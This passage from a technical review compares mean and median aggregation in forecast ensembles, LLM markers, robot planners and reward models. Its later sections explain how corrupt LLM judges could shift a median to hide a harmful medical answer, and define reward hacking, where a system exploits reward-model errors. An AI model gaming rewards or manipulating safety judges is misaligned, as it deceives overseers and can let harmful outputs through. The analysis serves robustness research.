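| 3 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

For cases one week ahead, the mean was slightly better than the median. For deaths one week ahead, the mean was much worse than assuming that nothing would change. Giving more weight to models with better past scores reduced the mean's figure for deaths from 1.81 to 0.65, which suggests that a few models with poor records caused most of its poor performance. Weighting did not improve the median. Sherratt and colleagues left out forecasts made around dates with heavily revised data and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, but the gap for deaths is large.

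### How much the median gained

Taylor and Taylor compared the median and mean of forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths over about 18 months ending in January 2022. The forecasts came from 60 models and covered the country as a whole, the 50 states and Washington, D.C. The median's weighted interval score was 7% better than the mean's for weekly deaths and 43% better for cumulative deaths, the total since the start of the pandemic. For the 95% intervals alone, the median's advantage was 8% for weekly deaths and 65% for cumulative deaths.

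The median's advantage was probably larger for cumulative deaths because most of the total is already known when a model makes its forecast. Sound models therefore forecast similar totals, and a model that starts from the wrong total produces a forecast far from all of theirs.

For national weekly deaths, the median's score was 2% worse than the mean's. A mean that weighted each model in inverse proportion to its past score gave the best 95% intervals for weekly deaths, 12% better than the ordinary mean. It did much worse than the median for cumulative deaths, because a weighted mean is still sensitive to outliers. A trimmed mean was almost as good as the median for cumulative deaths, improving on the mean by 40%.

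In an earlier study of forecasts of cumulative deaths over 40 weeks, up to January 2021, Taylor and Taylor had found instead that the mean generally beat the median, except in the first ten weeks. They attribute the reversal to outlying forecasts, which were clearly more numerous in the later data. The later results support this explanation, since the median's advantage over the mean for cumulative deaths grew from 9% in the first half of the new test period to 66% in the second. The set of models also differed between the studies, so the change in period may not be the only cause.

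The type of model mattered too. Many were compartmental models, which divide the population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered people and calculate how many move between them. The others included neural networks, simulations of individual people and methods that extend past trends. The table shows the improvement in score over the mean of all models.

| Models combined | Weekly deaths, mean | Weekly deaths, median | Cumulative deaths, mean | Cumulative deaths, median |
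|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 7% | 0% | 43% |
| Compartmental only | 5% | 4% | 40% | 41% |
| Others only | −8% | 4% | −27% | 41% |

In ensembles of only compartmental models, the mean and the median were about equally good. The median's large advantage for cumulative deaths therefore came from outliers among the other models. Taylor and Taylor suggest that simple trend-based models may have had trouble with sudden jumps in the reported totals. Forecasters who knew in advance which models would fail could have removed them and used either the mean or the median, but the median of all the models gave nearly the same result without that knowledge.

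### The model that foresaw the Delta wave

The extreme forecast is sometimes the right one. In July 2021, as the Delta variant began to spread in the United States, only one model in the US hub, Karlen-pypm, predicted rapid growth in cases, and it had the best score by a wide margin at that point. But it continued to predict growth as the wave began to subside, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. Similarly, in January 2022, JHUAPL-Bucky was one of the few models to predict the rise in Omicron cases, but it then overshot near the peak. Ray and colleagues report that at the start of new waves, no more than two models predicted the growth in cases accurately.

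The median nearly ignores a lone model that correctly predicts a surge at the start of a wave, but in a large ensemble the mean does little better. Suppose 19 models predict 100,000 cases and one predicts 300,000. The median is 100,000 and the mean is 110,000. If the lone model is right, the median misses by 200,000 and the mean by 190,000, only 5% less. If instead a software error makes the lone model predict 10 million and there are actually 100,000 cases, the median is exactly right, while the mean is 595,000 and misses by 495,000. The larger the ensemble, the less the mean gains from one correct outlier, but a sufficiently extreme error can still make it badly wrong.

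To benefit from a lone correct forecaster, an ensemble would have to give it much more weight than the others. Ray and colleagues tried to learn such weights from past scores. They used the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and made each model's weight proportional to

exp(−θs),

where s is the model's score relative to the baseline. With θ = 0 all weights are equal, and a larger θ favours the best models more strongly. At θ = 5, for example, a model with a relative score of 0.6 gets 4.5 times the weight of one with 0.9. Each week, the researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks.

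They used these weights to compute a weighted mean and a weighted median. The weighted median is the prediction at which the sum of the weights, added in order from the lowest prediction, reaches one half. In the hospital example, if the fifth model has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.1 each, the weighted median is 54. When one model has more than half the weight, the weighted median is always that model's prediction, so it can lose its protection against outliers.

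For deaths, the median with learned weights beat the ordinary median in nearly every week. Reported cases rise before deaths do, so good models could often foresee a change in the trend, and the same few models stayed near the top. The US hub adopted the weighted median for deaths in November 2021. It kept the equally weighted median for cases and hospital admissions, according to *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025).

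The learned weights made case forecasts worse in the second test period. The models that had recently done best often extended the current trend. During the Delta and Omicron waves, models that had predicted the growth were given more weight just as they began to overshoot. Ray and colleagues also calculated, in hindsight, the best weights for each week, and these changed too much for past performance to predict them well. Capping any one model's weight at 20% to 30% greatly improved the weighted case forecasts, mostly near the peaks, and the hub adopted a 30% cap in January 2022.

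Removing outliers before taking the mean would not solve the problem either. Several models predicted exponential growth in Florida and Texas that did not happen, and Ray and colleagues point out that those forecasts looked much like the few correct ones during the Omicron wave. A filter strict enough to remove the failed forecasts would probably have removed the correct ones too.

### Averaging quantiles or pooling distributions

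The hubs combine the members' quantiles at each probability level. Another way to combine whole distributions is a linear pool, which averages the members' probabilities for each outcome. If one model gives a 10% chance of more than 500 admissions and another gives 30%, the pool gives 20%.

The two methods treat disagreement differently. Take an example from Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, in which two models predict next week's cases. One gives a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. Averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The linear pool also has a mean of 110, but its variance is

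average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means = 62.5 + 100 = 162.5,

so its standard deviation is about 12.7. The second term is the members' disagreement, measured as a variance. If a clinic can handle 125 cases, the chance of exceeding its capacity is about 2% with averaged quantiles and 8% with the pool.

Averaging the quantiles discards the disagreement completely in this example. If the two means were 50 and 170 instead of 100 and 120, the averaged forecast would still have a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. Taking the median of the quantiles doesn't preserve the disagreement either. Ray and colleagues found that the median's 95% intervals usually ranked near the middle of the members' intervals in width.

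An ensemble can also use the median of its members' probabilities instead of their mean. Howerton and colleagues note that this usually gives the same result as the median of the quantiles. To see why, suppose three of five members have a 90% quantile of 500 admissions or fewer. The median of the 90% quantiles is then 500 or fewer. Those three members also give at least a 90% chance of 500 or fewer admissions, so the median of the probabilities is at least 90%. The two methods can differ when the number of members is even, because the median then averages the middle two values.

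Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice between averaging quantiles and pooling should depend on why the members disagree. Averaging quantiles suits models that are noisy estimates of the same distribution, while pooling suits models that represent different possible futures. They illustrated this with simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000, where half of the models assumed that immunity fades and half assumed that it lasts. With lasting immunity, there could be no more than 1,000 infections in a year. With fading immunity, the disease either died out after 500 to 1,000 infections or persisted and caused 1,500 to 2,000. Averaging the quantiles moved the upper peak of the forecast to between 1,000 and 1,500, where few of the simulated outbreaks ended. The pool kept both possibilities and scored better for 84% of the simulated outcomes.

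When forecasting the height of the outbreak's peak, the models disagreed mainly about how fast the disease spreads. Averaging their quantiles was better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the rates the models assumed.

A linear pool is also sensitive to outliers, mainly at the ends of its intervals. In an ensemble of 20 equally weighted models, one implausibly high forecast receives 5% of the probability. That hardly changes the middle of the pooled forecast, but it is enough to move the upper end of the 95% interval into the outlier's range. In simulations by Howerton and colleagues, adding a fifth model with an extreme rate of spread widened the pooled forecast of the peak. Trimming the highest and lowest probabilities improved the pool's score for 69% of outcomes.

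Hub ensembles have remained competitive for influenza since the pandemic. In *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025), the hub's ensemble beat a naive forecast of US influenza admissions, with an average weighted interval score of 19.6 against 22.3. For Italy's 2023–24 season, *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) ranks the national hub's ensemble second by weighted interval score and third by the error of its central forecast. Neither paper compares the mean with the median.

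Shandross and colleagues do make that comparison while introducing the hubEnsembles software package. They combined 42 models' forecasts of weekly US influenza admissions over the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons. The baseline in the table is again a naive forecast.

| Method | Weighted interval score | Error of central forecast | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
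| Linear pool | 34.4 | 52.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 37.7 | 52.1 | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of quantiles | 39.5 | 54.6 | 46% | 78% |
| Baseline | 47.1 | 57.2 | 50% | 78% |

The median beat the mean on every measure, but only by about 5% in score and central error. The linear pool scored better than either because its intervals were wider, although its central forecasts were no more accurate than the median's. The 95% intervals from the median and the mean missed the outcome about four times as often as they should have, while the pool's intervals had about the right coverage.

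The linear pool's lead may not carry over to other seasons. The 2022–23 season had an unusually large and oddly timed peak. Most models were too confident then, and wide intervals helped. In the milder season before it, the median and mean of the quantiles were more reliable. Shandross and colleagues also cite earlier research in which linear pools tended to give overly wide intervals for forecasts a few weeks ahead. For longer-term COVID-19 projections, where the models were more overconfident, a trimmed linear pool did best.

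## When does the median beat the average for AI models?

In the COVID-19 hubs, the median did better mainly because a few teams sometimes submitted absurd forecasts. Many ensembles of AI models have no such members, because they consist of repeated runs of one good model or of a few similarly good models. The mean and the median are then almost equally accurate. The median has a clear advantage when a member fails, for example when a robot plans its next movement from a blank camera image.

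### Ensembles of similar forecasters

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that uses a language model to forecast events. Each run independently searches the news and then gives the probability that the event will happen. The researchers ran the system ten times on each question in a public set and combined the ten probabilities in several ways. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

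| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A single run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Trimmed mean (highest and lowest dropped) | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |

Combining ten runs improved the score by about 0.004, but the choice of rule changed it by at most 0.0004. Asking a language model to read the ten forecasts and settle on a probability was worse than any of these rules, at 0.1168, partly because it gave outliers too much weight. (A version that first searched for evidence on the points in dispute scored 0.1125.)

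The runs did include outliers, for example when one of them missed a key piece of news. They do little harm because a probability has to be between 0 and 1, so one run out of ten can move the mean by at most 0.1. Suppose nine runs give 90% and one gives 0%. The median is 90% and the mean is 81%. If the event's true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

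If the nine runs are right and q is 0.9, this is 0.090 for the median and 0.098 for the mean. Such an outlier on one question in twenty would worsen the mean's average score by only 0.0004.

Errors that all the runs share matter more than the choice between the mean and the median. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, and neither the mean nor the median corrects this. They correct it by multiplying the log-odds of the forecast, log(p/(1 − p)), by √3, a factor from earlier theoretical work. Log-odds are zero at 50%, so this moves forecasts away from 50%, for example from 70% to 81%. Applied to the mean of the ten runs, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, an improvement about 30 times as large as the gap between the mean and the median.

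The correction may not help every model. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tried a similar one on a forecaster built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no clear overall gain.

With two members, the mean and the median are the same, and the only choice is how much weight to give each member. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, examined 1,121 pairs of language-model forecasters and learned the weights from past questions. In 11 of 16 groups of forecasters, they found a pair of weaker models that together matched or beat the group's strongest model. Adding more models did not consistently help.

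Peng and colleagues also review earlier work on larger ensembles. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) found that the median forecast of twelve language models was about as accurate as a crowd of human forecasters. Douven (2026) combined fifteen models and found that combination rules trained on past forecasts beat the classical ones. For such models, learning how to combine forecasts may improve accuracy more than replacing the mean with the median.

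### Marks for student essays

Whether the mean or the median looks better can also depend on the measure of accuracy. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark psychology assignments from three British universities. The table compares the mean and the median of the three marks with the human mark on 608 assignments. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large differences more than small ones.

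| University | Rule | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa | Exact matches | Average error in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Mean | 0.679 | 0.616 | 10% | 5.2 |
| Cambridge | Median | 0.666 | 0.568 | 27% | 5.1 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | Mean | 0.393 | 0.345 | 4% | 8.3 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | Median | 0.371 | 0.302 | 12% | 8.4 |
| Nottingham | Mean | 0.481 | 0.415 | 5% | 5.3 |
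| Nottingham | Median | 0.462 | 0.397 | 20% | 5.3 |

The mean was slightly better at ranking the assignments and had the higher kappa at all three universities. The median matched the human mark exactly about three to four times as often as the mean, but this is weak evidence that it is more accurate. The universities allow only certain marks (17 at Cambridge), and the models had to choose from the same list. The median of three permitted marks is always permitted, while the mean usually falls between two permitted marks. Rounding the mean to the nearest permitted mark would probably remove much of the median's advantage. The share of marks within three points of the human mark was almost the same for both rules.

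Both rules also kept the main error of all three models, which was to give marks too close to the middle of the scale. On average, the marks were about 12 points too high for assignments that people had marked below 50, and about 12 points too low for those marked 70 or above. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent.

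The models also tended to give marks that were too low, which is easier to correct. Corsi and colleagues estimated a constant correction from a separate fifth of the assignments, and it reduced a weighted mean's average error by about 0.4 marks. Switching between the mean and the median changed the error by at most 0.1 marks.

### When one run fails

A forecasting run sometimes fails outright, for example because a network connection times out. Murphy's system makes five runs per question and counts a failed one as 50%. If four runs give 95% and the fifth fails, the mean drops to 86%. Murphy therefore argues for averaging the log-odds instead:

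log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) = average of log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

where p̂ is the combined probability. The log-odds of 95% are 2.94 and those of 50% are 0, so the average is 2.36, which corresponds to 91%. The failed run costs 4 percentage points instead of 9.

The median is still 95%, so it loses nothing. The table shows what happens if the fifth run returns some other probability.

| Fifth run | Mean | Average of log-odds | Median |
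|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 91% | 95% |
| 2% | 76% | 83% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 76% | 63% | 95% |
| 0% | 76% | 0% | 95% |

Averaging log-odds protects against a run that returns 50%, but it is more sensitive than the mean to a run that is extremely confident and wrong. A single forecast of 0% overrides all the others. Murphy's system avoids this by restricting each run's probability to between 2% and 98%. In tests with real forecasts, averaging log-odds was only sometimes slightly better than the mean.

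The median looks best in the table only because the four matching runs are assumed to be right. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs forecast whether WorldAtlas.com would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run gave 28% because it found that the site used fixed map images that someone would have to redraw. The other four averaged 64%. The site did not make the change in time, so the outlier was closest, and leaving it out would have raised the mean forecast from 57% to 64%.

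The median also doesn't help if most runs fail. An earlier version of Murphy's system, built on the model Kimi K2.5, submitted a forecast in only 6% of its runs on prediction-market questions. The median of five such runs would almost always be 50%. The software can detect which runs have failed, so it can leave them out before combining the rest.

### Between the mean and the log-odds average

The mean and the log-odds average belong to one family of rules, the generalised means. If k members give a label the probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the generalised mean of order r is

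Mᵣ = [(p₁ʳ + … + pₖʳ) / k]^(1/r).

The power mean of order 1 is the ordinary mean. As r approaches 0, the power mean of order r approaches the geometric mean, which is the k-th root of the product of the k members' probabilities. It approaches the highest of those probabilities when r is very large and the lowest when r is very negative. The results for the different labels do not generally add up to 1, so one divides each by their total. For yes/no questions, order 0 is then the same as averaging the log-odds.

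In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) scored a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, where higher is better. They proved that for any order from 0 to 1, the combined forecast scores at least as well as its members do on average.

The proof relies on Mᵣ never falling as r rises. If r is at least 0, Mᵣ for the true label is at least the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the members' average score. If r is at most 1, Mᵣ is at most the ordinary mean. The labels' ordinary means add up to 1, so the total of the Mᵣ values is at most 1, and dividing by it cannot lower the score.

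Outside this range the guarantee fails. With two labels, suppose two members give the true label 90% and 1%. Taking the lower probability for each label gives 1% for the true label and 10% for the other. Dividing by the total raises the true label to 9.1%. This is below 9.5%, the geometric mean of 90% and 1%, so the combined forecast scores slightly worse than its members do on average. Orders above 1 can fail when the members agree about the true label and differ only about the others.

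Here too, the median can score worse than the members do on average. If three members give the true label probabilities of 1%, 1% and 99%, their average log score equals that of a single prediction of 4.6%, their geometric mean. The median is 1%, so it scores worse.

Whether a combined forecast is guaranteed to score at least as well as its members do on average also depends on the scoring rule. Averaging log-odds has this guarantee under the logarithmic score but not under the Brier score, where lower is better. If two members give 50% and 0.1% to an event that then happens, averaging their log-odds gives a forecast of 3%, which has a Brier score of 0.94, while the members' own scores average 0.62.

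Razafindralambo and colleagues tested the rules on ensembles of ten neural networks that differed only in their random seed. Every order from 0 to 1 beat the individual networks on all three data sets. The best order was between 0.3 and 0.5 for images of skin lesions and between 0.6 and 1 for film reviews. For photographs of 100 kinds of object, it was between 1.2 and 1.6, outside the guaranteed range.

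### Medians of probabilities and positions

On a yes/no question, the median probabilities of yes and no always add up to 100%, but with three or more labels the medians may not. Suppose three members give three labels the probabilities (50%, 50%, 0%), (50%, 0%, 50%) and (0%, 50%, 50%). The median for every label is 50%, so the total is 150%. Dividing each median by the total gives each label a probability of one third, the same as the mean. But if each member is certain of a different label, all three medians are zero, and they can't be divided by their total.

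A similar problem arises with positions and movements, which consist of several numbers. The usual method is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each number separately. If three plans would move a robot's gripper to the points (0, 0), (4, 9) and (10, 4), the coordinate-wise median is (4, 4), which is not one of the three points.

One alternative is the medoid, the prediction with the smallest total distance to the other members' predictions. In this example the total distances are 20.6, 17.7 and 18.6, so the medoid is (4, 9). The medoid is always one member's actual prediction, so its probabilities add up to 1 if the members' probabilities do.

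Another alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the predictions. It need not be one of the predictions itself. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median. It always lies within the region that the predictions enclose, so a geometric median of probabilities also adds up to 1. When three members are each certain of a different label, it gives each label a probability of one third. It has no simple formula, so a program has to approximate it in repeated steps.

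The difference between these rules matters most when the members fall into separate groups. Suppose some plans steer a robot 5 cm to the left of an obstacle and others 5 cm to the right. If three plans go left and two go right, the mean is 1 cm to the left, which may hit the obstacle, while the median is 5 cm to the left. With two plans on each side, the mean and the median both go straight at the obstacle, but the medoid still goes left or right because it is always one of the plans.

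### Robots with corrupted camera images

Jiang also measured how often the simulated robots succeeded with each rule. These robots combine several overlapping plans for each moment. In the main comparison, a robot arm had 50 attempts with each rule to move a can into a bin, and two of every seven plans came from camera images that Jiang had altered to mislead the robot.

| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
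| Latest plan only | 48% |
| Mean | 60% |
| Mean with slightly more weight on recent plans (standard method) | 60% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88% |
| Medoid | 94% |
| Medoid after dropping the two most distant plans | 96% |

The median and both medoids raised the success rate by at least 28 percentage points over averaging. The weighted and unweighted means did equally well, so the improvement came from limiting the influence of outliers, not from dropping the weights. With 200 attempts, the medoids' lead of 3.5 to 5 points over the median was not statistically significant.

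Jiang then compared the median with the standard weighted mean in 25 combinations of task, settings and amount of corruption. The median was never worse and was significantly better in 15 of them. The table shows results for two tasks in which the robot replanned every second time step.

| Corrupted plans in every seven | Can, mean | Can, median | Nut on a peg, mean | Nut on a peg, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
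| 2 | 60% | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| 3 | 34% | 68% | 67% | 84% |
| 4 | 22% | 30% | 41% | 60% |
| 5 | 8% | 14% | 38% | 38% |

When most plans are sound, the median always falls within their range, which explains its large advantage on the can task with two or three corrupted plans. When four of the seven plans are corrupted, there is often no sound majority, and the median can fall outside the sound range, but usually by much less than the mean does. The median still gained 19 points on the nut task at that level of corruption. Both rules always succeeded on an easier task, lifting a cube.

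The median helped less when the images were blank, as they might be if a camera driver failed. With two blank images in every seven, the median's success rate was 18 points higher than the mean's. With three, the lead shrank to 6.5 points (18.5% against 12%), and with four, the robot always failed. A plan made from a blank image is often wrong but still within the range of the good plans, so the median cannot exclude it.

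When no images were corrupted, the median and the average did equally well in five of eight settings. In the other three, the median ranged from 4 points worse to 7 points better, and none of the differences was significant. The median probably lost little because all the plans came from one network, so their errors were correlated.

In theory, the coordinate-wise median could combine parts of different plans into a movement that makes no sense. It matched a single plan exactly in only 0.03% of 82,432 time steps with some corruption, but it stayed close to one. Its typical distance to the nearest plan was 13% of the average distance between plans. Jiang did not test the method on a physical robot, and the method cannot help systems that make only one plan at a time.

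### Boxes around objects in images

Each model in *FORUM* draws a box around a described object, such as the only non-silver car in a picture. A program groups the boxes that overlap, keeps the group that the most models support, and combines the boxes in that group.

The test set had 1,142 examples. The researchers measured the accuracy of each combined box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A lenient test required a result of at least 50%, and a strict test at least 90%. One ensemble had three models of similar quality, while the other included a model that drew loose boxes and passed the strict test only 4% of the time on its own.

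| Rule | Similar models, lenient | Similar models, strict | One loose model, lenient | One loose model, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 69.4% | 34.5% | 70.2% | 16.7% |
| Mean weighted by members' accuracy | 69.4% | 34.5% | 70.7% | 33.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 69.2% | 38.4% | 70.3% | 36.7% |
| Medoid | 69.1% | 37.2% | 69.8% | 37.2% |

The choice of rule hardly mattered on the lenient test, because even a loose box usually covers enough of the right object. On the strict test, the loose model cut the mean's success rate to 16.7%, compared with 36.3% for the best member alone. Weighting the models by accuracy recovered most of the loss, but it requires examples with known answers. The median and the medoid did slightly better and don't need such examples.

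The medoid's advantage is that it comes from a single model, so a user can trace a mistake to that model. But with three models, the selected group often contains just two boxes. Both are then equally good medoids, and the program picks the one whose model comes first in a fixed order. The coordinate-wise median of two boxes is their mean, so it offers no protection against a loose box.

In the ensemble with the loose model, the medoid failed the lenient test on 30% of examples. Most of these failures were not due to the rule, because in 72% of them none of the three models had located the right object.

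## Does the median still protect when members are attacked or optimised against?

The median may protect less against attacks than against accidental errors, because an attacker can choose the errors that do the most damage to a particular aggregation rule. How well it protects depends largely on what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls a few members can set their predictions freely, while one who controls only the input can look for an input that misleads many members at once. Even without an attacker, a system that learns to score well with an ensemble can end up exploiting the members' errors.

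### Corrupted judges

If an attacker controls fewer than half of the judges, the median stays within the range of the honest scores, but the attacker can still move it within that range. Suppose five judges score an answer and the attacker controls two of them. The honest judges give 1, 2 and 3, so their own median is 2. If the attacker gives 100 twice, the mean rises to 41.2 and the median rises to 3, the highest honest score. Two scores of 0 would instead lower the median to 1, the lowest honest score.

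*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) makes the stronger claim that two unreliable judges out of five "cannot corrupt the verdict". The judges are language models that rate AI-written medical answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as false information and loss of privacy. The system flags an answer as critical if the median score for any kind of harm is at least 0.4. According to the paper, two unreliable judges leave the median of the other three unchanged. This is true if one unreliable score is above that median and the other is below it, but not if both are on the same side.

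In one of the paper's examples, five judges rated an answer about typhoid fever 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70 for false information. The median was 0.60, high enough to flag the answer, and no other kind of harm reached the threshold. An attacker who controlled the judges that gave 0.50 and 0.70 could have changed both scores to 0. This would have lowered the median to 0.30, and the system would not have flagged the answer. In another example, no judge gave a score above 0.30 for any kind of harm, so an attacker could not have got that answer flagged by controlling two judges.

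In general, two corrupt judges can get an answer flagged if a single honest judge gives it at least 0.4 for any of the seven kinds of harm. To hide a harmful answer, they need at least one honest score below 0.4 for each kind of harm that would otherwise flag it.

Two corrupt judges who push scores in the same direction move the median by one place in the ranking of honest scores, whatever the size of the panel. With nine judges, for example, the median moves from the fourth to the fifth of the seven honest scores. Adding honest judges helps because neighbouring scores are then usually closer together. The attacker has more influence when the honest judges disagree, and these judges often did. One model's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average, and another's scores for false information were 60% below average.

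When scores have a fixed range, the mean also limits the damage corrupt members can do, and it is sometimes safer than the median. If the honest scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, two corrupt scores of 1 raise the mean from 0.2 to 0.52 but the median only from 0.2 to 0.3. If the honest scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the same attack raises the mean from 0.37 to 0.62 and the median from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Inputs that mislead many members at once

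An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) note in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that changes that mislead one model often mislead others too. An attacker may therefore be able to mislead most of an ensemble without controlling any of its members.

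A majority vote would help a great deal if the members failed independently. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the vote's failure rate would then fall exponentially as members are added, and gives a similar result for correlated members that are diverse enough. But if each member fails on the input more than half of the time, adding members makes the vote worse.

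In practice, members' failures are often correlated. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tests ensembles that detect attacks in network traffic, using adversarial examples carried over from other models. The examples succeeded 60% of the time against a majority vote, 55% against averaged probabilities and 52% against a model trained to combine the members' outputs. Majority voting, the counterpart of the median for labels, did worst, although the differences were modest.

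Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a rule called CrossMax to make the median more useful against such attacks. An image classifier gives each label a raw score, and the label with the highest score wins. Adding the same number to all of a member's scores does not change its prediction, so the general level of its scores is arbitrary. CrossMax removes this difference in three steps:

1. From each member's scores, subtract that member's highest score.
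2. From each label's scores, subtract the highest score that any member now gives that label.
3. Take the median for each label.

In the example below, members A and B correctly prefer "cat". An attacker has made member C extremely confident that the picture shows a car.

| | Cat, raw | Dog, raw | Car, raw | Cat, adjusted | Dog, adjusted | Car, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
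| Member B | 14 | 13 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Member C | 2 | 1 | 30 | −28 | −28 | 0 |
| Mean | 7 | 5.7 | 13.3 | −9.3 | −9.7 | −3 |
| Median | 5 | 3 | 10 | 0 | −1 | −4 |

The mean gives "car" with either set of scores. The median of the raw scores also gives "car", because B's scores are all high. Only the median of the adjusted scores gives "cat".

CrossMax did very well at first. In an ensemble of ten small networks, it was 17 times as accurate as ordinary averaging on attacked photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories. Fort and Lakshminarayanan then applied a version of the rule to predictions from different layers of one larger network, which saw each image at several resolutions with added noise. They reported that this network correctly classified about 72% of attacked images from CIFAR-10 and about 48% from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

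Most of this robustness disappeared in a later test. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the larger network with the published code. Its accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the standard set of attacks, but fell to 11% and 14% under stronger attacks designed for this defence. CrossMax and the random noise had made misleading images harder for the standard attacks to find, but such images still existed for most photographs.

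These figures are corrected, because a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation allowed larger image changes than the rules permitted. Zhang and colleagues did not retest the ensemble of ten networks. The ensemble's 17-fold advantage was measured with the same family of standard attacks, so it may be overstated too.

Another approach is to prove that small changes cannot alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, the system classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label's true share of the votes is at least p, then in the standard version of the method no change smaller than

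σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, this limit is 0.64 for p = 90% and 1.16 for p = 99%. The system abstains if it cannot show that p is above one half.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, extend this method to ensembles whose networks learned from images with different amounts of noise. They recommend the geometric median for small changes, when the networks are confident, and a mean weighted by accuracy for larger changes. But they describe computing the geometric median by averaging log-probabilities, which is a different rule, so it is unclear which of the two they tested. Either way, the guarantee comes from the noise and the vote count, not from the median.

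### Reward models and reward hacking

A reward model scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers train it on pairs of answers where a person has marked the better one, then use its scores to improve a language model. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

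Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gains reward by exploiting such errors instead of doing better work. Singha (2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for visible cleanliness, so it hides the rubbish (*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*). An ensemble of reward models should make this harder, because an answer that one model overrates may get ordinary scores from the others.

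Before anyone takes the median of several reward models, their scores need a common zero. The usual training method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer B to answer A is

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(B) − r(A)])),

where r is the reward. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so a model can add any constant to all its scores for one prompt and fit the training data equally well. Such constants raise the mean by the same amount for every answer and do not change which answer wins. They can change which answer has the higher median, as the following scores from three reward models show.

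| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Answer B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer A, shifted | 12 | −8 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Answer B, shifted | 11 | −9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the shifted rows, model 1's scores for both answers are 10 higher and model 2's are 10 lower. Each model still scores the same answer higher, but B now has the higher median. Model 3's score is always in the middle, so it alone determines the median. The minimum has the same problem.

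Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small penalty during training, proportional to (r(A) + r(B))² for each pair. The penalty pushes the two rewards towards opposite sides of zero without constraining the difference between them. Reward models that learn from ratings of single answers do not need this correction.

### Ensembles of five reward models

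Eisenstein and colleagues made one of the most detailed comparisons of rules for combining reward models. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using a different random seed for each copy. They then fine-tuned each copy on human preferences five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. They grouped these into ensembles of five whose members differed in either the pretraining seed or only the fine-tuning seed.

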